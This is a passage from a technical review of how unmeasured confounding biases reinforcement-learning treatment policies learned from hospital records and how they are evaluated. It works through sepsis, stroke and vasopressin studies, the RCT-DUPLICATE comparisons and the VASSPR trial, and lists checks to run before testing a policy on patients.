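With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, knowing u could at most double or halve the odds of treatment. The analyst then finds the highest and lowest policy values that any hidden factor within the limit could produce. For the thousand patients, ignoring chance variation, they are:

| Γ | Deaths if everyone is treated | Deaths if no one is treated | Change in deaths from treatment (points) |
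|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 15.2% | +19.3 |
| 1.5 | 27.3% to 45.2% | 13.2% to 18.0% | +9.3 to +31.9 |
| 2 | 23.8% to 54.8% | 12.3% to 20.9% | +2.9 to +42.5 |
| 3 | 20.2% to 61.6% | 11.3% to 26.7% | −6.5 to +50.2 |
| 6.53 | 16.4% to 68.9% | 10.3% to 42.5% | −26.1 to +58.6 |

Severity raises the odds of treatment by a factor of 6.53, so only the last row fully allows for confounding that strong. An analyst who considered Γ = 2 cautious would still conclude that treatment increases mortality. The sign of the effect becomes uncertain once Γ exceeds 2.27, which is also the crude risk ratio. By the last row, the bounds contain the true effect, but they are too wide to show which treatment is better.

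The right Γ can't be calculated from the records. A common approach is to hide each recorded variable in turn, see how much difference it makes, and assume that the hidden factor is no stronger. That assumption can be badly wrong when the recorded variable is a poor measure of the hidden factor. In the previous section's example, learning that the severity flag is positive raises the odds of treatment by a factor of 3.5. Among unflagged patients, learning that a patient is a severe case raises them by a factor of 15. In this example, a limit of 3.5 would still leave the sign of the effect uncertain, which is enough to stop a harmful recommendation.

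### Policies that are safe in the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turned such bounds into a way of choosing a policy. Their method compares each candidate π with a baseline π₀, such as current practice, under the least favourable hidden factor that Γ allows. With V as a death rate, it picks the policy that minimises:

max over hidden factors within Γ of [V(π) − V(π₀)]

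The method keeps the baseline if no candidate beats it in the worst case. Kallus and Zhou proved that if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from errors due to limited data. They tested the method on synthetic data and on data from a large clinical trial.

In the thousand-patient example, the doctors' decisions lead to a death rate of 22.5%. With Γ = 2, the worst-case death rate for "never treat" is 20.9%, so the method would adopt that policy as an improvement, but the real death rate would be 26.0%. With Γ = 3, the worst case rises to 26.7% and the method keeps current practice. Treating everyone would be better than current practice, but the method can't determine this from the records alone.

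Staying with current practice has to mean leaving the decision to the doctor. A program that merely copied the doctors' treatment rate without seeing severity would raise the death rate to 23.3%, as shown earlier. Deferral avoids this. For a policy that defers when a patient's treatment effect could be either helpful or harmful, as in the diuretic study, Gutman and colleagues calculate the value as:

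V(π) = P(recommend) × E[Y under the recommendation | recommend] + P(defer) × E[Y | defer]

The last term uses the recorded outcomes, so it assumes doctors will keep treating deferred patients as they did before. That assumption may fail if the program defers the hardest cases to doctors who have come to rely on it. Gutman and colleagues advise trying several levels of allowed confounding to see how many patients the policy defers on, and checking whether it defers more often on vulnerable groups.

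### Confounding at every step

Bounds become much wider when doctors make a series of decisions. In the previous section, a patient's weight reached 262,144 after 18 steps, each contributing a factor of 2. If Γ is 1.5, the true weight at each step could be anywhere from 1.67 to 2.5, so the product over 18 steps could range from about 9,800 to 14.6 million. Two patients with identical records could therefore differ in weight by a factor of nearly 1,500. The worst-case calculation can make almost any policy look terrible by giving the high weights to patients who died, or excellent by giving them to patients who survived.

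Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, showed that even slight confounding at each decision can heavily bias an evaluation. They proposed narrower bounds for cases where the hidden factor directly affects only one decision, such as when a doctor chooses the first antibiotic partly by how the patient looks on arrival, then makes later choices from recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis care and of help for autistic children, these bounds were tight enough to be useful. But doctors in intensive care look at the patient before every change of dose, so the assumption that the hidden factor directly affects only one decision will often be wrong there.

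In *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) assume a hidden factor that stays the same throughout a patient's illness. They limit how far it can change the odds of moving from one state to the next, rather than the odds of treatment, and set the limit by hiding each recorded vital sign in turn. They tested the method in a sepsis simulator where the hidden factor was diabetes, which 20% of patients had. For ten diabetic patients, the worst-case estimate was an average improvement of 3.4 over the recorded care, and the policy achieved 7.4. For ten patients without diabetes, the estimate was a loss of 0.5, and the policy gained 5.0.

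The policies did better than their worst-case forecasts, but the results varied greatly between patients. The recorded care was also easy to beat because the simulated doctor acted at random half the time. A vital sign happened to be a reasonable guide to the severity of diabetes in this simulator, but there would be no way to check this in real records that left the severity out.

### Caution about scarce data is not caution about confounding

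Many offline reinforcement learning programs are called "pessimistic" because they lower the estimated value of a treatment when the records contain few examples of it. This guards against choosing a rarely used treatment because a handful of patients did well. It helps with poor overlap and small samples, but unlike the worst-case methods just described, it does not allow for the effect of unrecorded severity on the outcomes of common treatments.

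Suppose a pessimistic program scores each option in the thousand-patient example by the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its death rate. Those limits are 18.0% without treatment and 39.3% with it, so the program still withholds treatment. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the limits are 15.4% and 35.0%. The allowance for scarce data has nearly disappeared, but the bias is as large as before. Bounds on confounding at a given Γ, by contrast, stay equally wide however many patients the records contain.

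Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine the two kinds of protection in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. They use instruments, negative controls and proxies from several data sets to correct for hidden factors, then apply pessimism to the statistical uncertainty that remains. The correction depends on the same assumptions as in a single study, plus others about which relationships stay the same across hospitals. They support the method with mathematical guarantees and numerical experiments, but have not tried it on patients.

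da Costa Cunha and colleagues also tested a program that uses proxies to adjust for hidden confounding. It earned 65% more reward than standard learning, but only in simulated tasks that they had built to contain confounding. In such tasks the researchers decide what the hidden factor is and make sure that valid proxies for it exist.

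## Judging a learned policy on past data

Before a learned policy is tried on patients, researchers usually estimate how well it would have worked for patients already in the records. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the standard methods are importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust evaluation. In their usual form, all three assume no hidden confounding. If sicker patients were more likely to get a helpful treatment, and the records don't fully capture how sick they were, the treatment can look harmful, and a policy that withholds it can score well on all three methods.

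### Three methods that share an assumption

For importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's reported gain, Gottesman and colleagues write the estimate for N patients as:

V(π) = (1/N) Σ wₙ × Rₙ, where wₙ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

Rₙ is the outcome of patient n, and the product runs over all of that patient's decisions. Each factor is the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy π, divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy π₀. If the new policy always picks a single treatment in each situation, a patient's weight is zero whenever the doctor chose differently even once. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which makes the estimates more stable but introduces some bias.

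Fitted Q-evaluation predicts outcomes instead of weighting patients. It trains a model to satisfy:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))]

This equation differs from the AI Clinician's only in that the value of the next state s′ assumes the treatment that the policy under test would give, rather than the best available treatment. The analyst then averages Q over the patients' starting states, using the policy's choice of first treatment. The method can evaluate a policy even if no patient's care matched it throughout, but only by predicting what the records don't contain.

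The learning program's own estimates of Q are a poor test of its policy because the program chose treatments for their high estimates. In the Korean stroke registry, Rhee found that such estimates of a policy's gain were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Pei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their evaluation models separately from the critic that selected treatments. But the evaluation models and the critic were trained on the same doctors' decisions, so unrecorded severity could bias both in the same way.

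Doubly robust evaluation combines the two, as in the single-decision version described earlier.

The example of the thousand patients shows that the three methods can agree and still be wrong. Suppose an analyst evaluates "never treat" without the severity column. Importance sampling gives each of the 620 untreated patients a weight of 1/0.62, so their 94 deaths count as 152 in 1,000, or 15.2%. Fitted Q-evaluation predicts a 15.2% risk of death for everyone left untreated. The doubly robust method corrects that prediction by the average error among untreated patients, which is zero, so its estimate is also 15.2%. With severity included, all three methods give the true figure of 26.0%.

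The methods can also fail for reasons unrelated to confounding. Gottesman and colleagues compared them on sepsis records, using a scale from −100 to +100. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range. Estimates from a model of how patients change were much more stable but too high. The model's estimate was about 70, although a value of 50 would already have meant that nobody died. Weighted doubly robust estimates varied less than weighted importance sampling, but had some of the model's upward bias.

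### How many patients the estimate rests on

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test set. On average, only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, because every other patient's doctors had departed from it at least once. With a death rate of about 21%, the margin of error for 25 patients is roughly 16 percentage points.

Those 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group. A short stay gives the doctor and the policy fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, whose records averaged six steps.

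Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weight the effective sample size. The more usual definition also accounts for unequal weights:

effective sample size = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

The effective sample size is the number of patients with non-zero weight if those weights are all equal, and smaller otherwise. In the stroke registry, Rhee calculated an effective sample size of 94 from 44,894 patients, although the policy made only two decisions for each. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. A weight that large means the model of the doctors' behaviour gave a probability of about one in a quadrillion or less to choices the doctors had actually made. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which does not use these weights but still has to predict the results of treatments that similar patients rarely received.

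A large effective sample size does not rule out confounding, and omitting a confounder can make it larger. When the thousand-patient records include severity, the evaluation of "never treat" has an effective sample size of 375, because each untreated severe patient is weighted to represent five severe patients. If severity is missing, all 620 untreated patients have equal weight and the effective sample size rises to 620, so the wrong estimate appears to have more evidence behind it than the right one.

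Analysts can increase the effective sample size by testing policies close to current practice, or policies that allow several treatments in each state. Gottesman and colleagues recommend both, partly because a doctor could then choose among the suggestions. Analysts can also cap the largest weights, but this biases the estimate. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) checks whether weighting balances sepsis patients' characteristics over as many as 18 steps. As with a single decision, balance on recorded characteristics doesn't show that unrecorded ones are balanced.

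Some researchers use a simpler test, plotting the death rate against the difference between each patient's actual dose and the recommended one. The result is often a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree, which seems to support the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and another that never treated anyone. Both also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors these were indistinguishable from the learned policy's curve. Most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the curves mainly showed that patients on higher doses died more often.

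### A rule for starting vasopressin

The best-known recent study to compare outcomes by agreement with a learned policy is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). It covered 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Doctors can add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to start it. The researchers used the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a program to decide every hour, for up to five days, whether to start vasopressin. They tested the learned rule on the records of 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere in the United States.

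The table compares the rule with doctors' decisions for the 10,217 patients. All rows except the first show medians at the time vasopressin started.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 points on the study's reward scale (confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours when care matched the rule to hours when it did not. Matching was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

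Ordinary confounding by indication would tend to make vasopressin look harmful. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a study of other records, reports that 53.8% of patients given vasopressin died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. This form of the bias can't explain a result in favour of more vasopressin. But doctors often reserve vasopressin as a rescue for patients who are getting worse, which can make early use look beneficial.

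Suppose 1,000 similar patients are on norepinephrine, the rule recommends vasopressin for all of them at hour 4, and vasopressin has no effect on survival. Doctors start it at hour 4 in 100 patients chosen at random. Of the other 900, 200 deteriorate and receive it later.

| Vasopressin | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Started at hour 4 | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Started later, as a rescue | 200 | 120 (60%) |
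| Never started | 700 | 150 (21%) |

Patients who started early died half as often as those who started late, although the drug had no effect. A fair comparison would include all 900 patients who did not start at hour 4, of whom 270 (30%) died.

The main OVISS analysis included patients who never received vasopressin, so it compared more than early and late use. How much this problem affects it depends on how it counted the hours after a late start. If those hours counted as disagreeing with the rule, deaths among patients given late rescue treatment would make the rule look better, but if they counted as agreeing once the drug was running, the same deaths would make it look worse. A supporting analysis was more exposed because it included only patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who eventually received it. Kalimouttou and colleagues intended this restriction to reduce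 confounding, but in the example above it creates the false benefit.

Adjusting for severity hour by hour can correct the comparison if the records show the deterioration that led to the rescue. The OVISS researchers adjusted for age, other diseases, blood pressure, lactate, organ failure, norepinephrine dose, fluids, ventilation and kidney support, with much of this data updated every hour. They had no data on the source of infection, the microbiology results or how long doctors took to control the source, for instance by draining an abscess. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, also lists heart ultrasound, slow refilling of the skin's capillaries and changes within the hour as missing. A doctor might well start vasopressin because of one of these.

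### How robust the vasopressin result is

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46. This is close to the value for the 1996 catheter study, which found an apparent harm that later trials did not confirm. The same formula gives only about 1.27 for the end of the OVISS confidence interval closer to no effect.

The study also used a negative control outcome, whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. Agreement with the rule had no clear association with this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is only weak reassurance, because the test would probably show no association even if confounding were strong. Unrecorded severity makes death more likely, but there is no obvious reason why it would affect whether the death falls in an odd or an even hour.

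As a negative control exposure, the researchers used a rule that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins in every patient, and found no clear association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). But starting vasopressin at two hours could itself affect survival. If starting earlier were generally better, one might expect this rule to show some benefit too.

The main result also depended on training choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or gave later rewards slightly less weight. Adding features of the hospital and intensive-care unit to the Pittsburgh analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with a confidence interval (0.75 to 1.01) that just included no effect. The estimates still suggested a benefit in this analysis and in the one with less weight on later rewards,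 so these results weaken the finding but don't contradict it.

Critics have questioned the reward as well as raising confounding. The program lost 20 points for a death and gained one for every hour survived in intensive care, plus points for improvements such as a lower norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line calculates that a patient who recovers and leaves after 24 hours gets the same survival score as one who dies after 44. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, argue that many small rewards could outweigh the penalty for death. They also object to the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, such as waiting until lactate exceeds 4 or norepinephrine exceeds 0.7. Thresholds of 2 and 0.25 would be closer to current guidance, and comparing the learned rule with them would show whether it adds anything to the advice to start earlier.

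Murray and colleagues consider the apparent survival benefit larger than expected from randomised trials. The kidney result is also surprisingly strong, as agreement with the policy was associated with roughly half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47). *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* found no such benefit in patients with cirrhosis. This is only indirect evidence against OVISS, because the study did not require patients to have sepsis and addressed a different question about timing.

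Defenders of the study do not claim that the program outperforms doctors. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS supports starting vasopressin earlier, as guidelines already suggest, but does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues point to a trial in which patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, although the difference between subgroups could have been due to chance. The Bottom Line supports testing such a program in patients, with a human checking its decisions. Lesnick, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, calls it interesting but not practice-changing.

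Careful adjustment can't settle this dispute. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reviewed studies of the related question of whether to start vasopressors before patients have had all their fluids. Six of nine non-randomised studies met the criteria for a low risk of bias, yet two of those six reached opposite conclusions. The review explains that this rating shows that investigators adjusted for the confounders they could measure, but cannot show that they removed confounding by unmeasured severity. OVISS is good evidence that a trial of earlier vasopressin is worthwhile, but it doesn't establish that following the rule would save lives.

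### Subtracting prognosis from the reward

Rhee's stroke policy appeared to outperform physicians by 0.0101 when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. This apparent advantage fell to 0.0025 after Rhee subtracted predicted prognosis. Rhee attributes the difference to "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the reward reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as the effect of treatment. According to Rhee, this is separate from confounding in the choice of treatment, and an E-value can't detect it.

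But, as noted earlier, subtracting a quantity fixed before treatment can't change the true difference between two policies. If f(x₀) is the prognosis predicted from a patient's starting condition, the value of any policy becomes:

V′(π) = V(π) − E[f(X₀)]

The last term is the same for every policy, so if the estimated difference changes, the cause must be an error in learning or evaluation, or some other change to the reward.

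In one of Rhee's comparisons, subtracting prognosis from the final reward but not from the early penalty made the policy appear worse than physicians by 0.0065. Also subtracting the predicted part of the early penalty made it appear better by 0.0025. The second subtraction can't change the true difference between policies, yet the estimate moved by 0.0090, almost as much as the original gain. In Rhee's test, a shift of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.279). Rhee also trained a separate policy for each reward, so the learned policies may differ. But the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, so any such difference would reflect an error in learning.

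Rhee calculates that confounding in the final reward accounts for 218.6% of the fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025. But that step also removed the penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery, so the percentage may not reflect confounding alone.

Subtracting prognosis can still be a useful test of whether an evaluation has adjusted for recorded severity. In the thousand-patient example, the overall death rate is 42% for severe patients and 9.5% for mild ones. If an analyst subtracts these predicted risks from the outcomes, the death rate is 2.4 points lower than predicted for treated patients and 1.5 points higher for untreated patients. An evaluation that ignores severity would then find a benefit of 3.9 points instead of 19.3 points of harm. An evaluation that compares patients of the same severity would find a benefit of 7 points with or without the subtraction. If the records lack severity,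 the predicted risk is 22.5% for everyone, and the 19.3 points of apparent harm remain.

The fall in Rhee's estimate may therefore reflect estimation error and ordinary confounding by recorded severity that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully removed. The example also shows a drawback of the method, which removed nearly half of the true benefit because the prediction came from patients under current care and already included some of the treatment's effect. Rhee estimates that up to 27% of the effect may have been lost this way in the stroke study. The loss could be greater if the prognosis model used information from after treatment. The preprint describes its 743 inputs as baseline features, but it lists disability at discharge and length of stay among the variables removed only for the policy's smaller set of inputs.

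Rhee calculated an E-value for the gain of 0.0101 by dividing the gain by its standard error and treating the exponential of the result as a risk ratio, a conversion Rhee acknowledges is non-standard. The result was 18.37, which in a standard E-value would suggest that only extreme confounding could explain the gain. With Rhee's method, a smaller standard error produces a larger E-value even if the gain stays the same. Under other assumptions about the standard error, the preprint gives values of 35.79 and 302.43. The gain is equivalent to about 0.06 points on a seven-level disability scale, where Rhee takes one point as the smallest important difference. The preprint, by a single company author, needs independent replication.

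### Reading individual cases

Summary scores can hide recommendations that a doctor would immediately recognise as wrong. Ji and colleagues developed trajectory inspection to find them. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions, and selected cases in which the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good outcomes. Clinicians then compared each patient's medical notes with several courses that the model simulated.

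One patient was recovering from heart bypass surgery, and her notes showed signs of fluid in the lungs. Her doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid, and she went home in good condition. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor. This treatment would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

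The recommendation was based on very little evidence. The state appeared 632 times in the training data, and doctors had chosen the recommended treatment only six of those times. All six patients survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. If both treatments carried the same 8% risk of death, all six patients would still have about a 60% chance of surviving, so their survival doesn't show that the recommended treatment was better.

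The other patient they describe had advanced lung cancer and died after moving to comfort care. In every simulated course, he survived at least 90 days on fluids and vasopressors. The diagnosis was in the notes but not in the model's inputs.

These cases led Ji and colleagues to look for similar problems throughout the data. In 52.8% of simulated courses that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records. This happened partly because the developers had cut off long stays after 20 steps and recorded the patient's eventual outcome at that point, so the model counted patients who were still very ill as having left intensive care.

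Two unusual patients can't show how often a policy is wrong, and Ji and colleagues say that such cases don't prove a fundamental flaw. Their first selection rule can detect only excessive treatment. Confounding by indication usually makes a policy recommend too little treatment, so reviewers should also select patients for whom the policy recommends much less treatment than doctors gave.

### Checks to make before a trial

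The checks below start with those that need the least extra work. A failed check is a reason to go back to the data or the question before continuing.

1. Score "never treat" with the same method as the learned policy. If it beats current care and the treatment is known to save lives, the evaluation has failed, as it did for the AI Clinician's zero-drug policy. The analyst should repeat the check with every evaluation method. For Gottesman and colleagues, "never treat" came out best with one form of importance sampling but not with a doubly robust method on the same data. In *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), a method designed for hidden treatment decisions ranked "always give fluids" above "never give fluids" in 500 sepsis stays. That is a more plausible order, but the study included only stays with complete data over 20 decision stages, which may exclude early deaths. A sensible ranking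 can also hide a large remaining bias, and the check reveals little when nobody knows whether the treatment works.

2. Look for reversals by severity. The analyst plots the recommended treatment against each recorded sign of severity, alongside what doctors gave. Treatment that falls as patients get sicker suggests confounding, poor overlap or comfort care, and the plot alone can't say which. A flat line is also a warning if doctors' treatment rises steeply. The check can miss a policy that gives every patient too little, and it can't test a sign that nobody recorded.

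3. Reproduce a known trial result using the same records and methods. For a policy on vasopressin timing, the analyst could first see whether the data agree with existing trials of the drug. A clear mismatch may reveal errors in timing, eligibility or adjustment, or a real difference between the patients. As with albumin, a match supports only the average estimate for that question.

4. Use a negative control outcome, such as an earlier collapse at home. A difference that remains after adjustment reveals confounding. Finding none is reassuring only if the control depends on the kind of severity that influenced the doctors, which the odd and even hours in OVISS probably did not.

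5. Read individual cases with clinicians who know the ward. They should see some patients selected for large disagreements in either direction and others selected at random, since the policy may also be wrong where its advice looks ordinary. This can uncover a diagnosis, operation or treatment preference missing from the model. It can't measure the policy's effect on survival, and reviewers may find a mistaken recommendation convincing if the notes leave out what the doctor saw at the bedside.

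## Testing a learned policy in patients

A policy can pass every check on past data and still be based on a confounded comparison. Randomisation removes the confounding because chance decides who gets the treatment. If researchers toss a coin for each of the thousand patients, each group will have, on average, 200 severe and 300 mild cases. This holds even if nobody recorded severity or could say what made some patients look so ill. With treatment, 95 of 500 die (19.0%), and without it, 130 of 500 die (26.0%), so the difference is the true benefit of 7 percentage points.

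One group may still get more severe cases than the other by chance. The confidence interval, which here runs from about 2 to 12 points of benefit, allows for this and would narrow around the true effect in a larger trial. The interval from the hospital's ordinary records narrowed around a wrong estimate of 19.3 points of harm.

### Testing a drug and testing a policy

A drug trial estimates the average treatment effect, E[Y¹ − Y⁰]. A policy trial assigns patients to care under the policy or to usual care, and estimates V(π) − V(clinicians' policy). In the thousand-patient example, the death rate is 19.0% under the policy "treat everyone" and 22.5% under the doctors' decisions. The policy's benefit is 3.5 percentage points, half the drug's average benefit, because doctors already treat most of the patients who gain most. To have an 80% chance of detecting these benefits, the drug trial needs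 about 1,100 patients and the policy trial about 4,200.

A drug trial can also help evaluate a policy, because the researchers know each patient's chance of treatment. To evaluate "treat only severe cases", an analyst counts 80 deaths among the 200 severe patients assigned to treatment and 30 among the 300 mild patients assigned to no treatment. The total is 110 deaths in 500 patients, or 22.0%, which is the policy's true death rate. But if a policy covers 18 decisions and the trial randomised only the first, doctors made the other 17, and confounding can return.

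### How often studies of records agree with trials

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, applies the designs of drug trials to American insurance records and compares its results with those of the trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on 32 trials. For each, the team registered a protocol in advance and tried to balance the two groups on more than 100 pre-treatment characteristics.

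The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. In 66% of pairs, the estimate from records fell within the trial's confidence interval. The share was 88% for the 16 trials whose designs the team could copy closely and 50% for the other 16, although the team chose that split after the main analysis. The agreement is also a best case, since the team picked trials for which the records contained the main confounders.

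Predicting a trial's result before it is known is a harder test. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives predictions for seven trials, two of which were among the 32. Six have results so far, and four of the six predictions fell within the trial's interval. One of those four, PRONOUNCE, stopped early with an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have fallen within it. The table shows hazard ratios for some of the trials from both sets, except that the trial result for COBRRA-VTE is an odds ratio.

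| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SOUL (predicted) | Diabetes | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| GRADE (predicted) | Diabetes | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| COBRRA-VTE (predicted) | Blood clots | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

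In LEADER and SOUL, adjustment removed nearly all of a large bias. In IMPACT, the adjusted estimate still had the wrong sign.

Ten of the 32 trials compared a drug with placebo. By a count from the published results, agreement was no worse for these: 7 of the 10 estimates fell within the trial's interval, compared with 14 of the other 22. However, in place of placebo the team used another drug that it expected to have no effect on the outcome, so it never compared treated patients with untreated ones. *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Nonrandomized Real-World Evidence Studies*, a summary of the first ten emulations, reports that comparing drugs with similar indications made the results more valid. The project therefore can't show how well records would work for comparing treatment with no treatment.

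For three of the ten, the substitute belonged to a much cheaper, older class of drugs, and the researchers expected differences in patients' wealth to bias the result. In all three, the new drug looked better in the records than in the trial, with hazard ratios 9% to 19% lower. Two of the three still counted as agreeing with the trial, so a yes-or-no measure can miss a consistent bias.

Wang and Schneeweiss did not sort the trials by how strongly severity drives prescribing. Two similar lung-disease trials, IMPACT and POET-COPD, both found a benefit where patient records suggested none or even harm. This may reflect confounding by indication, which would produce the same pattern if doctors gave the stronger inhaler to sicker patients. But both trials also made patients stop their usual medicines on entry, which may have worsened the comparison group's outcomes, and ordinary records can't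 reproduce that step. Wang and Schneeweiss say that the effects of such design differences, chance and leftover confounding are hard to separate.

Chance affects trial results too. Two trials of the same clot drug, EINSTEIN DVT and EINSTEIN PE, gave hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, while the estimates from patient records were 0.75 and 0.67.

None of the 32 trials tested an intensive-care treatment. Three of them started patients on drugs in hospital, where insurance claims don't record drug use, so the claims-based emulations of those trials began after discharge and left out patients who had already died. Good agreement between trials and emulations for diabetes drugs is therefore weak support for a policy that adjusts vasopressors every hour.

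### Vasopressin from drug trials to a trial of timing

Vasopressin in septic shock is a more relevant comparison because researchers have studied it with several designs. NEJM Clinician describes VASST, a double-blind trial in which 778 patients already on low-dose norepinephrine received either vasopressin or more norepinephrine. A study description from SYFRAH reports no overall difference in deaths, but fewer deaths with vasopressin among patients with less severe shock. It adds that a later trial, VANISH, did not confirm this pattern. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that VANISH started vasopressin early, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16 µg/kg/min, and links the drug to less need for kidney replacement therapy.

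Murray and colleagues cite a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) across randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. But VASST and VANISH tested which drug to give, not when to start it. VASST's result in milder shock doesn't show when to start vasopressin either, because patients assigned to norepinephrine were not assigned to receive vasopressin later.

Studies of records can compare start times, but the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin begins is a sign of severity. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, discusses a study of 1,409 patients by Sacha and colleagues. Patients who started vasopressin at 28 µg of norepinephrine a minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9 µg. Waiting might have harmed the first group, or they might have been sicker. According to Rimawi, hours since shock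 began had no significant association with death after adjustment for severity.

White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, emulated a target trial with 3,105 patients, using the g-formula to handle changes in severity over time. They estimated that 18.45% of patients would die in intensive care within 30 days if they started vasopressin within six hours, compared with 19.34% otherwise (relative risk 0.95, confidence interval 0.93 to 0.98). The E-value for that relative risk is about 1.3, so a weak hidden confounder could explain the whole estimated benefit. Their abstract uses both "usual care" and "no vasopressin" for the comparison, but these differ because some patients under usual care start the drug later.

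In late 2025, an opinion piece in ICU Management & Practice argued that there was a coherent case for starting early, and that the rule learned in OVISS, which also favoured an earlier start, confirmed the findings of the other observational studies. But all these studies relied on recorded severity to make patients comparable, so the same missing information could have biased them in the same direction.

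Results from VASSPR, a trial of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, were reported in October 2026. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial compared two rules at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. One rule recommended vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other when it reached 0.4. Each hospital was randomly assigned one rule to use first, then switched rules every month. Doctors could depart from the rule for any patient.

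HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports results for 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% died under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one. The rules did change care. Among patients whose treatment was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. The median dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was 0.14 µg/kg/min under the lower threshold and 0.34 µg/kg/min under the higher one.

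If the two groups were about equal in size, the 1.2-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 2.9 points, ignoring any similarity between patients at the same hospital. The result is compatible with both the small benefit that White and colleagues estimated and no benefit. Peltan concludes that hospitals can take a more conservative approach. That is reasonable for an expensive drug with no demonstrated benefit from starting early, but the trial doesn't prove that waiting is equally safe.

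VASSPR weakens the general case for starting early, the part of OVISS that its defenders thought most useful. But it did not test the learned rule, which chooses a starting time for each patient. A rule that picked the right patients could still help even if lowering the threshold for everyone does not.

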